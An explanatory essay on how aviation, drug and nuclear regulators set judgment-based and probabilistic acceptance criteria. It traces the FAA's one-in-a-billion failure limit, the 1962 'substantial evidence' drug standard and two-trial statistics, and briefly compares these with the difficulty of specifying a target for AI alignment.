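# Judgment-based and probabilistic acceptance criteria in aviation, medical and nuclear certification

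## What an acceptance criterion decides

An acceptance criterion is the standard a product must meet before a regulator allows its use. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors apply such criteria to products that can kill many people if wrongly approved, and in all three fields the wording of the criteria needs interpretation. Under US rules, a failure that would bring down an airliner must be "extremely improbable", a new drug needs "substantial evidence" that it works, and a reactor must give the public "adequate protection", a phrase Congress did not define. Engineers and scientists attach numbers to some of these phrases and rely on extensive testing, modelling and expert review to apply each one. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence have recently begun to borrow these methods.

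### Three kinds of criterion

Some acceptance criteria are pass/fail tests. A builder who needs a beam to carry two tonnes can hang two tonnes from it and see whether it breaks, and two people who disagree about the result can load another beam from the same batch. The test still depends on some judgment, because somebody had to decide what load to use, how long to leave it hanging and how much margin to add. But those decisions are made before the test, and the result does not depend on who observes it.

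Other criteria state a probability, and someone has to estimate whether the product meets it. For example, a town might want a flood wall that the river will top, on average, no more than once in a hundred years. An engineer fits a curve to the highest river level in each year on record, perhaps sixty years in all, and reads off the height of a hundred-year flood. A second engineer who prefers a different curve, or who doubts that the next sixty years will resemble the last, gets a different height. The engineers agree on what the town asked for but disagree about the estimate.

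A doctoral thesis usually has to make an original contribution to knowledge. No instrument measures originality, so the thesis has to satisfy qualified examiners. They read it, compare it with the earlier work they know, question the candidate and give their reasons. Another panel might decide differently, though on most theses it probably would not. The examiners' training, the written reasons, the precedents and the chance of an appeal keep the standard from being arbitrary.

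Certification mixes these kinds of criteria, sometimes within a single rule. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes acceptable but not compulsory ways for makers of large airplanes to show that their systems are safe enough. It covers failure conditions, which are states of the airplane caused by one or more failures or errors. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition. This is close to a yes-or-no check, although the FAA allows exceptions for failures it agrees are so physically implausible that they will never happen. Each catastrophic condition must also be extremely improbable, which requires an estimate, and the evidence as a whole must convince the FAA, which requires judgment.

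The FAA also uses a different kind of criterion when probabilities cannot be estimated. It exempts emergency lighting, and some failures of the equipment that helps people leave the cabin, from the probability rule because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can estimate the probability of the scenarios. For this equipment, it asks for particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

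### Harm, tolerable risk and evidence

Any certification regime has to decide what counts as harm, how much risk of that harm is tolerable, and what evidence is enough to show that a product stays within the limit. A criterion can be clear on one of these questions and open to dispute on another.

For airplane systems, the FAA requires failure conditions with worse effects to be rarer.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Probability allowed, in words | Allowed average per flight hour, on the order of |
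|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

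The definitions of harm are fairly precise. "Multiple" deaths means two or more, and mechanics and ground crew working beside the airplane count as well as the people aboard. The circular's definition of external events does not include sabotage, so the scale covers accidents, and other rules cover deliberate attacks. The limits on tolerable risk are numerical but allow some leeway. For the two rarest classes, the FAA says that a calculated probability up to three times the limit could still pass as "on the order of" it.

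Regulators elsewhere set limits on tolerable risk in other ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI risk management compares with older practice, cites British nuclear limits under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for each year of a plant's operation is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In the wide range between them, the number alone doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. The review also describes the principle that a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and a European transport principle under which a new system may bring no more risk than the best existing ones. Applying the first principle requires a judgment about what is practicable, and applying the second requires a good estimate of how safe the existing systems are.

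The aircraft criterion is open to dispute over what evidence shows compliance. The FAA says that meeting the numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It generally regards a calculation alone as too little to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because the methods are too uncertain. Testing also falls short for complex, integrated systems, because engineers may be unable to identify every state the system can enter, or may face more tests than anyone could run. For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously the maker specified, built and checked the system. The rigour required depends on how bad the failure would be.

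US drug law is comparatively specific about evidence. It requires adequate and well-controlled investigations and experts qualified to assess them, but it sets no figure for tolerable risk, and reviewers weigh harms against benefits drug by drug. For US reactors, the amount of tolerable risk is an open question, because the legal test is "adequate protection" and the numerical safety goals that regulators later adopted are not that test. So when two people argue about whether a product is "safe enough", one can mean the size of the limit and the other the quality of the proof. Two engineers may agree that one in ten million is the right limit but disagree about whether a given analysis shows that the airplane meets it.

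### Two meanings of probability

A probability can be a long-run frequency, the share of times something happens over many similar occasions. If a thousand of the ten million tyres a company has sold burst in their first year, the chance of a first-year burst is one in ten thousand, and that is a fact about the tyres. A probability can also be a degree of belief, the confidence that the evidence gives someone in a claim. When a geologist sees a 10 percent chance that a fault runs under a proposed dam, the fault is either there or not, and the 10 percent describes how much she knows rather than a frequency, so the results from one borehole could raise her figure to 90 percent without any change in the ground.

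People check frequencies by counting. They can't check the geologist's belief about a single dam that way, but they can check many of the geologist's beliefs together. About one in ten of the things the geologist gave a 10 percent chance should turn out to be true. Statisticians call this property calibration. It is a much weaker check for the tiny probabilities used in certification, because the events are too rare for anyone to observe enough of them.

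Regulatory figures often express both a frequency and a belief. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition "is predicted to occur" over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the hours those airplanes will fly. That is a frequency, but almost none of the flying has happened at the time of approval, so the regulator has to decide whether to share the applicant's belief about it.

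Past service supplies the counts needed to estimate the rate of a common failure, but not the rate of one rarer than anything on record. Suppose a type of valve has run for a million hours without jamming. Dividing jams by hours gives an implausible rate of zero. The record is good evidence that jams are rarer than about one in 300,000 hours, but poor evidence that they are any rarer than that. A true rate of one in ten million hours and a true rate of one in ten billion would both very probably have produced the same record, so choosing between them requires adding something the record does not contain.

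An analyst can use a model to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has ever seen. Suppose an airplane has two hydraulic systems, and plentiful service data show that each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems together, such as a mechanic filling both with the wrong fluid, double failures happen about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as calculated. A service record too short to include a double failure would not reveal the error. The FAA guards against this by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent of one another.

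The other addition is judgment. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew or a maintenance team will make a mistake. Where safety depends on the pilots' response to a failure, it asks engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists to consider whether a crew would recognise the problem and could deal with it in time. If the warning signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilots take the corrective action, so a judgment about people enters the calculation as a certainty. Where historical data are sparse or missing, as Ziosi and colleagues note, analysts may have to ask experts for the probabilities. Models also depend on judgment, since somebody chooses which failures to include and which to treat as independent.

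### Reading a rate

Safety statistics come per flight, per departure and per flight hour, as the International Federation of Airworthiness points out, and the choice of unit changes what a figure means. In the hourly form, 1 × 10⁻⁷ means one event, on average, in ten million hours. A single airplane flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log that many. A fleet gets there quickly. Picture 1,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours:

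- At 1 in 100,000 per hour, a failure condition occurs about 750 times, a little less than once per airplane.
- At 1 in 10 million, it occurs seven or eight times in the whole fleet, which fits the FAA's description of an extremely remote condition as one that may happen "a few times" in the life of the type.
- At 1 in a billion, the expected number is 0.075, or roughly a 7 percent chance that the fleet ever sees that particular condition.

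The hourly average can mislead about short flights. Analysts normally divide the probability of a condition on a typical flight by the average length of that flight. If a fault can occur only at landing, with a one in a million chance each time, its rate is 1 in a million per hour on an aircraft type that makes one-hour flights and 1 in 10 million per hour on a type that makes ten-hour flights, even though passengers run the same risk on either flight.

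Nuclear engineers measure operating experience in reactor-years. One reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so ten reactors over ten years make 100 reactor-years, as do 100 reactors over one year. Adding them up assumes that the reactors are similar enough for experience at one to apply to another. If 400 reactors were running worldwide, they would add 400 reactor-years every calendar year, and an accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would happen about once every 25 years.

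Nuclear and aviation figures are not directly comparable, even when converted to the same unit. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is about 1.1 in 100 million per hour, some eleven times the figure for a catastrophic failure condition in an airplane. But the aviation figure applies to one failure condition at a time, and an airplane has many. A nuclear figure may add together every accident sequence an analyst has identified at a plant, and the event it counts may be damage to the reactor's fuel, which need not hurt anybody outside the plant.

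### The comparison with AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals and behaviour its developers intend, including where they cannot check. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that alignment will have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first occasion on which a misaligned system could do too much harm to allow another attempt. People have done difficult things at the first attempt before, and Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. But the Moon landing's engineers had a clear criterion of success, because they knew where the Moon was and anyone could tell whether the craft had landed on it. With alignment, Joe Rogero writes in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct* (2025), "no one has a very precise concept of where the target even is". On this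 view, AI developers may have one chance to meet a standard that nobody can state exactly or check beforehand, so past engineering feats are a poor guide to their prospects.

Others reply that certifiers also work without crisp tests. The FAA approves an airplane type long before the fleet has flown enough hours to confirm the required failure probabilities, relying on evidence that its engineers find convincing. Drug reviewers decide whether evidence is substantial, and reactor licensing in the United States rests on a phrase that the statute does not define. On this view, alignment differs from an airliner or a reactor only in degree, though those who hold to the original claim think it differs in kind.

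## Controlled trials become the standard for drugs, 1938–1991

Before 1938 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, could not refuse a drug. The government could seize a drug or prosecute its maker only once the drug was on sale, and only if it was adulterated or wrongly labelled. From 1938 the FDA could refuse a drug, but until 1962 it could not refuse most drugs for failing to work.

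A mass poisoning in 1937 showed how little the existing law covered. The S. E. Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, analysts found exactly the ingredients the company had declared. The company's only offence was calling the product an elixir, a name the law reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

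Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938. The act required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although, according to the FDA's history, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act on it in time. The law had the FDA judge safety but not effectiveness. When Hynson, Westcott & Dunning recommended its drug Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods, FDA staff told the firm that its studies were too loosely controlled to justify the claims, but they let the application take effect in 1953. The Supreme Court described these events in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), which FindLaw reprints.

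### The 1962 amendments

The push for proof of effectiveness came out of an inquiry into drug prices, which a Senate subcommittee under Estes Kefauver opened in December 1959. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware reviewed the testimony. Charles May, a professor of paediatrics, said that doctors had believed in leeches for centuries on the basis of collected impressions. Louis Goodman, a pharmacologist, complained that even the best companies sent the FDA masses of anecdotes and uncontrolled studies. Harry Dowling, a professor of medicine, wanted researchers to compare groups of patients and use double-blinding, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug. The industry did not oppose the principle. Eugene Beesley, who ran Eli Lilly and chaired the manufacturers' association, told the senators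 that a company should have to submit "substantial evidence" that its drug did what it claimed.

On July 19, 1962, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported a bill that did not define its standard for proving that drugs worked. President Kennedy objected that an undefined standard would not assure the public that drugs worked as claimed. By then thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it for the American market, as *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Kelsey had held the drug back under the 1938 safety rule, and the scandal was about its harm, not its effectiveness as a sedative, but it still gave the bill momentum. The committee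 met again and wrote a definition, and Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments on October 10, 1962, without the price controls that Kefauver had wanted.

The new law ended automatic approval. The FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application, and no new drug could go on sale until the agency approved it.

### What the definition asks for

The definition now stands in section 355(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, and each phrase in it settles something.

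Substantial evidence means "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Clinical investigations are studies in patients. A controlled study compares the drug with something else, because many patients recover unaided and others feel better because somebody is treating them. Since the evidence must consist of such investigations, testimonials do not count, however many there are. In 1970 the FDA issued regulations setting out what an adequate study needs, including a written plan, a method of assigning patients to groups that minimises bias, and a stated method of analysis. The FDA recognised four kinds of comparison: no treatment, a placebo (dummy treatment), an established therapy, and the past record of similar patients. It allowed comparison with past records where the course of a disease was predictable, as it was at the time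 for acute leukaemia in children.

The investigators must be "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. The Senate committee listed poor qualifications as a ground for rejecting a claim, separate from any fault in the study.

Under the next phrase, the evidence must be such that "it could fairly and responsibly be concluded by such experts" that the drug works. The committee chose "could" after rejecting a "preponderant evidence" test, under which a claim would have needed the support of most qualified experts. It rejected that test because it expected "a difference of responsible opinion" in drug testing frequently, if not usually. Suppose five cardiologists read a well-run trial in which patients given a drug had fewer heart attacks, and two of them suspect that the healthier patients happened to land in the treated group. The FDA may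 still approve the drug if the other three conclude that it works and the trial fairly supports that conclusion. But if nobody has run a trial, the FDA must refuse the drug even if all five are certain from treating their own patients that it works.

The manufacturers' association read the phrase more generously, arguing before the Delaware court that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in, even if the majority disagreed. The judge rejected this because the experts' belief has to rest on investigations of the required kind. An FDA reviewer therefore judges whether competent people could responsibly draw the conclusion from the particular studies under review.

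Experts must be able to conclude that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". The manufacturer chooses the claim. The definition of substantial evidence sets no minimum size of benefit and does not require the drug to work better than those already on sale. The drug must have the effect under the "conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling", so the evidence must apply to a particular dose, disease and kind of patient. Excellent evidence that a drug works against pneumonia does not legally count as evidence that it works against bronchitis, unless the FDA accepts that it is relevant.

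In the Hynson case, the Supreme Court distinguished the precise 1970 criteria from those that require judgment. A reader can easily check whether a report includes a summary of its methods of analysis. Other criteria require "adequate assurance" that the patients were "suitable", and the Court thought that words like these did not lend themselves to clear-cut definition. Specialists can disagree about whether a trial meets such criteria, and the Court warned that the FDA might not be entitled to refuse a company a hearing for failing to meet them.

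### Safe for a stated use

Congress did not define "safe" in this way. The FDA must refuse a drug if the applicant has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, so the applicant bears the burden of proof. But safety is also judged "for use under the conditions" in the labelling. A medicine that damages the hearing of one patient in fifty could be safe for treating an infection that would otherwise kill, and unsafe for treating a sore throat. A single maximum rate of harm could hardly suit both uses.

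The FDA's decisions on novobiocin, an antibiotic that caused rashes and liver disorders, show how it weighed risks against benefits. Expert panels advised the agency either to withdraw the drug or to restrict its use, because it worked against few organisms and bacteria quickly became resistant to it. The FDA kept it on the market as a second choice against staphylococcal infections, under highly restrictive labelling. The Upjohn company also sold novobiocin at half the usual dose in combination with other antibacterial drugs, the best known being Panalba. Despite the lower dose, the FDA judged the risk of these products unacceptable and ordered them off the market, because they had the same hazards and the combination had no proven benefit.

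An ineffective drug can do harm even when it is chemically harmless. Kefauver and four other senators argued in 1962 that doctors usually prescribe an ineffective drug instead of an older one that works.

More recently, Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, but stated that this did not change the criteria for approval. The weighing continues after approval because trials are small compared with the population that will take the drug. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 treated patients have about a 74 percent chance of including no case of it. The U.S. Code therefore directs the FDA to withdraw a drug, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, when new experience shows that it is unsafe or that substantial evidence of its effectiveness is lacking.

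### The drugs already on sale

Congress also applied the new standard to older drugs. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on proof of safety, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. Thousands of near-copies, known as "me-too" drugs, had never gone through an application. Manufacturers had two years to produce evidence of effectiveness. In June 1966 the FDA, already stretched by new applications, contracted the review to the National Academy of Sciences and its research council, which appointed thirty panels of six physicians each. Over two years the panels examined some 4,000 formulations from 237 firms, working largely from the best data the firms could supply. The National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969) was their final report to the agency.

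The panels assessed about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. They judged only 434 drugs, roughly one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed, but they rated only about 7 percent of the drugs ineffective or ineffective as fixed combinations. Most drugs received intermediate ratings such as "probably effective" and "possibly effective", or were found effective for some uses and not others.

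These figures are consistent because some count claims and others count drugs, and because an unsupported claim may still be true. Many of the studies dated from years when nobody had to prove effectiveness. The FDA then spent decades acting on the findings, in a programme it calls *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* includes the agency's later answer to a congressional committee about the results. Of about 3,400 products reviewed, the FDA had found some 2,225 effective for at least one use by 1984 and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 cases were still open. Nearly a third of the products had therefore been on sale without legally acceptable evidence that they worked.

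Upjohn defended Panalba by pointing to 23,000 doctors who prescribed it regularly, more than 750 million doses since 1957, and average sales of over $30 million a year for Panalba and its sister products. It also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials, among which the FDA could find only three partly controlled studies. The Sixth Circuit ruled in *Upjohn Co. v. Finch* (1970) that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors did not, on their own, amount to substantial evidence.

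The ruling is less perverse than it can seem, because a long record of use is weaker evidence for a drug than for a machine. Engineers treat a long service record as some of the best evidence they have. A valve that jams has plainly failed, and hours without a jam are evidence of reliability. But a patient who recovers after taking Panalba might have recovered without treatment, or on tetracycline alone, an established antibiotic that was its other ingredient. Without a comparison group, 750 million doses cannot distinguish these possibilities, whereas a controlled trial with a few hundred patients might.

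The FDA first issued its criteria for adequate studies in September 1969, but the Delaware court struck them down because the agency had not invited comment. The FDA followed the proper procedure and reissued them in May 1970, and the same court upheld them. In 1973 the Supreme Court endorsed the criteria in the Hynson case, observing that the hearings behind the 1962 law showed a marked concern that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". The Court also allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to a company that had no qualifying studies to present, as it doubted that the agency could ever clear ineffective drugs from the market if it had to hold a hearing on every drug the panels had questioned. Hynson did get a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its evidence on Lutrexin was enough for one. The Court was divided on this point, which illustrates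 how qualified readers can differ on whether a study is adequate.

### The arithmetic of two trials

Nowhere does the definition ask for two trials. It speaks of "investigations", in the plural, and for decades the FDA's usual expectation was two pivotal trials, meaning controlled trials on which an approval chiefly rests. (The exceptions, for approvals on one trial or on a surrogate measure such as a blood count, grew in importance after 1991.)

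The statistical case for a second trial is that an ineffective drug is much less likely to pass two trials by luck than one. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favourable no more than 2.5 percent of the time. This error rate of 0.025 is called one-sided because it counts only lucky results in the drug's favour. The chance that an ineffective drug passes two independent trials is at most 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give the chances as 250 in 10,000 for one trial and 6 in 10,000 for two.

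That is the chance that an ineffective drug passes. A patient or a regulator would rather know the chance that a drug that has passed is ineffective, which can't be calculated from the error rate alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate drugs work and each trial has 90 percent power, meaning that an effective drug passes 90 percent of the time. On average, one trial passes 270 of the effective drugs (300 × 0.9) and 17.5 of the 700 ineffective ones (700 × 0.025). Requiring two trials passes 243 effective drugs (300 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 0.4 ineffective ones. The table repeats the calculation for a batch in which only 100 of the 1,000 work.

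| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Ineffective share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | One | 270 | 17.5 | 6.1% |
| 300 | Two | 243 | 0.44 | 0.18% |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.56 | 0.69% |

If a fraction *p* of candidate drugs work, and a useless drug passes with probability *a* and an effective one with probability *w*, then the useless share of drugs that pass is (1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *pw*]. For one trial, *a* is 0.025 and *w* is 0.9, and for two trials both are squared.

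With one trial, the share of approved drugs that are useless rises from about one in sixteen in one batch to one in five in the other, although the trials are equally strict. The difference comes entirely from the starting rate, *p*, which nobody observes directly. It cannot be estimated from the pre-1962 review, because "unsupported" covered both false claims and claims that nobody had tested properly. An analyst has to assume a rate from experience with similar drugs or from how well the biology is understood, so a test that looks purely mechanical depends partly on judgment. In a June 2026 draft guidance, described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA warned that the usual 0.025 threshold may be too lax for a single trial when a drug had little chance of working to begin with.

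The second trial also rejects drugs that work. In the first batch it rejects 27 of them along with about 17 that do not work, and in the second it rejects 9 along with about 22. Whether either result is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to withhold a useful drug compared with selling a useless one, which these figures do not measure.

Squaring the error rate is valid only if the two trials' errors are independent, just as multiplying the failure rates of two hydraulic systems is valid only if no single mistake can disable both. Suppose a drug has no effect on pain but causes a dry mouth, so patients guess they are taking it and report feeling better. If that bias lets the drug pass a trial 20 percent of the time, it passes two such trials 4 percent of the time, more than sixty times the nominal figure. Prasad and Makary, who argue against insisting on two trials, similarly say that even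 three or four studies can mislead if they have a poor control group or dubious endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures).

Selecting which trials to count can do similar damage. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 0.6 percent chance of at least two successes, nearly ten times the chance if it ran only two. Reviewers can allow for this only if they know about the failures, and the statute requires applicants to submit full reports of their investigations.

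### Two standards for devices

Congress brought medical devices under a comparable regime, but with a different standard, in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Devices range from tongue depressors to artificial heart valves, and surgeons often cannot give a patient a convincing dummy version. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Before selling a device in the riskiest class, a maker generally needs FDA approval, which requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The law explicitly requires the FDA to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness, a balancing that drug reviewers had inferred from the word "safe".

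For devices, Congress kept the test of what qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude, but allowed the FDA to accept "valid scientific evidence" short of a well-controlled trial. Under the agency's regulations, this can include partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Upjohn's 750 million doses would have counted for more under this rule, although the FDA still excludes isolated case reports and random experience.

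Most new devices that need the FDA's review before sale are not held to that standard, because the 1976 law lets a maker instead notify the FDA at least 90 days ahead and show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. Originally, that earlier device had to date from before May 28, 1976, when the law took effect. Under the definition Congress adopted in 1990, the new device must have the same intended use as the old one. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that leave it as safe and effective and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

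Reviewers can judge equivalence more easily than safety because they have a particular product to compare with, but the result is only as good as that product. Many of the original devices went on sale before any law required evidence for them. A device cleared as equivalent can also serve as the comparison for the next, so after ten small steps the newest model may have little in common with the one on sale in 1976, and reviewers may never have compared the two.

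## Aircraft certification adopts one in a billion, 1960s–1988

Early airworthiness codes mostly told designers what to build. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules suited airplanes with simple, self-contained systems, where one failure seldom affected anything else. Electrical systems were the exception, because the same supply powered several systems needed for safe flight. American rules came to require that no "probable malfunction" disable a system essential to controlled flight or a safe landing, but the FAA did not define such terms numerically until 1982.

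Until 1970 the FAA's engineers relied on what they called the single-fault test, in which they assumed that one thing had failed and asked whether the airplane would survive. The FAA later admitted that the name was misleading, since the engineers also had to consider undetected faults and faults that the first one would cause.

Automatic landing systems made this approach hard to sustain. Vincent writes that in the early 1960s these systems had so many connections and dependencies that their safety was no longer obvious, and regulators found the old prescriptive rules too constraining. Regulators began to specify a level of safety and left designers to show, by analysis and tests, that they had reached it. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing, was even more complex, and its regulators needed to decide what that level should be.

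### Deriving the number

The FAA sets out the reasoning in a historical appendix to the 2024 edition of its advisory circular. British regulators, writing a standard for Concorde in the 1960s, started from the accident rate:

1. They took the probability of a severe accident from any cause to be on the order of one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems. Severe accidents of that kind should therefore happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.
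3. They assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the total. That left one per billion flight hours for each condition.

In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The third step came later than the others. The Concorde standard limited all catastrophic conditions together to one in 10 million hours, but set no figure for an individual condition. While certifying the airplane, the regulators found it burdensome and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard and show that the probabilities added up to less than the limit. To avoid this, they assumed there were 100 such conditions and wrote each one's share of the limit, one in a billion hours, into the general British code.

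Nobody had counted 100 catastrophic conditions on Concorde or any other airplane, and the FAA itself calls the number "theoretical", but the overall limit depends on it. An airplane with 500 such conditions, each exactly at one in a billion, would have a catastrophic system failure about once in 2 million hours. That is five times the rate the British had meant to allow, even though every condition would pass. With 20 conditions at the limit, the rate would be one in 50 million hours. Dividing the overall limit equally among the conditions was also a convenience. Regulators could have given a larger share to conditions that are hard to prevent and a smaller share to the rest without changing the total.

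Dividing the total gives each failure condition its own one-in-a-billion limit, and an airplane is likely to have more of these conditions as designers add safety-critical functions. The FAA says it adopted the numbers mainly to keep the spread of such functions from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit for each condition can't guarantee that, because it doesn't tighten as the number of conditions grows.

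Vincent's account of the origin is slightly different. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, and a tenth of that is four in 10 million. Regulators wanted to improve on the record, so they tightened the figure to one in 10 million and then divided it among 100 assumed conditions. The two accounts reach the same limit, although their starting accident rates differ by a factor of four. Without the tightening, Vincent's figures would have given a limit of four in a billion. The Concorde standard dates from the 1960s, so this version may be a later justification. In both accounts, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rounded accident rate, a rough fraction and an assumed number of conditions.

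### No single failure, however unlikely

British regulators at first set no numerical probability limit for individual catastrophic conditions because they already had a stricter rule for single failures. Under this fail-safe principle, no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. When they later introduced the one-in-a-billion limit, they did not apply it to single failures. The FAA likewise tells designers to assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during any flight and to ensure that the airplane survives.

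Suppose a designer can move a control surface with either one very strong rod that breaks once in 100 billion hours, or two ordinary rods that each break once in 100,000 hours and can each do the job alone. If the two break independently, both break in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The single rod is ten times safer by these figures, yet the rule rejects it and may accept the pair. A good reason to prefer the pair is that fleets fly enough hours to measure an ordinary rod's failure rate, whereas nobody will ever observe a rate of one in 100 billion, so the case for the single rod depends on trusting a model of it.

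Duplicating a part, such as a rod, only improves safety if one event can't break both copies. Designers therefore combine backups with other techniques, such as physical separation, crew warnings, parts that mechanics can inspect, and extra strength for unforeseen conditions. The FAA says that one such technique is seldom enough. It has also judged some arrangements with little calculation. In the 1982 edition, it said it would generally expect the simultaneous failure of two reliable, independent systems, each with its own internal backup, to be extremely improbable.

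The rule has exceptions, which depend entirely on judgment. In the 1988 edition, the FAA allowed experienced engineers to decide, in very unusual cases, that a failure was not a practical possibility. The reasoning had to be so plain that any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that the failure would not occur. A long service history without the failure could support the argument, but the FAA said it "can never be enough". The 2024 edition added that applicants may not use probabilities to make this case. Because any expert would have to agree, the test is stricter than the one in American drug law, where it is enough that qualified experts could responsibly conclude that a drug works.

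The FAA also accepts some single failures that would be catastrophic only in certain outside conditions, provided that those conditions are extremely remote. Other regulations cover some dangers instead, including those involving airframe strength, the airplane's handling and engine rotor bursts, so the one-in-a-billion limit never applied to everything that could bring an airplane down.

### The American editions of 1982 and 1988

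The FAA revised its rule in 1970 to make applicants consider combinations of faults as well as single ones, and introduced terms such as "extremely improbable". It first gave official figures for these terms on September 7, 1982, in the first edition of the circular, *System Design Analysis* (1982), partly to reduce differences in how people interpreted them.

That edition divided events into three classes by their probability per flight hour. Probable events had a probability on the order of 1 in 100,000 or greater, and improbable events 1 in 100,000 or less. Extremely improbable events, at one in a billion or less, were "so unlikely that they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgment required considering them. The FAA called these ranges goals and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact. The failure of a non-essential function could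 be probable, but the failure of an essential function had to be improbable. The failure of a critical function, which would prevent the airplane from continuing to fly and landing safely, had to be extremely improbable.

The middle class, "improbable", was so wide that it covered both a condition at 1 in 100,000 and one 5,000 times rarer, at 1 in 500 million. The FAA expected applicants to agree with it on a suitable limit within this range, with lower limits for worse effects. Two applicants with similar designs could therefore have ended up with different limits.

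The second edition replaced the first on June 21, 1988. The FAA now classified failure conditions as minor, major or catastrophic, and said that more severe major conditions should be rarer than less severe ones. European regulators kept a separate "hazardous" class from the British code, and the FAA added its own when it rewrote the rule in 2024. The figure for catastrophic conditions stayed at one in a billion throughout. The FAA says it kept the Concorde values because using them with fail-safe design and engineering judgment has continued to achieve acceptable safety in service.

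In 1988 the FAA also excluded software from the numerical method. It had raised concern about software errors in digital equipment in 1982, and it now said that nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after development and testing. It referred applicants to a separate industry standard for developing software, which relies on development assurance. The FAA could therefore certify an airplane with calculated failure probabilities for its pumps and wiring but not for errors in the software controlling them.

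### Calculating the rate

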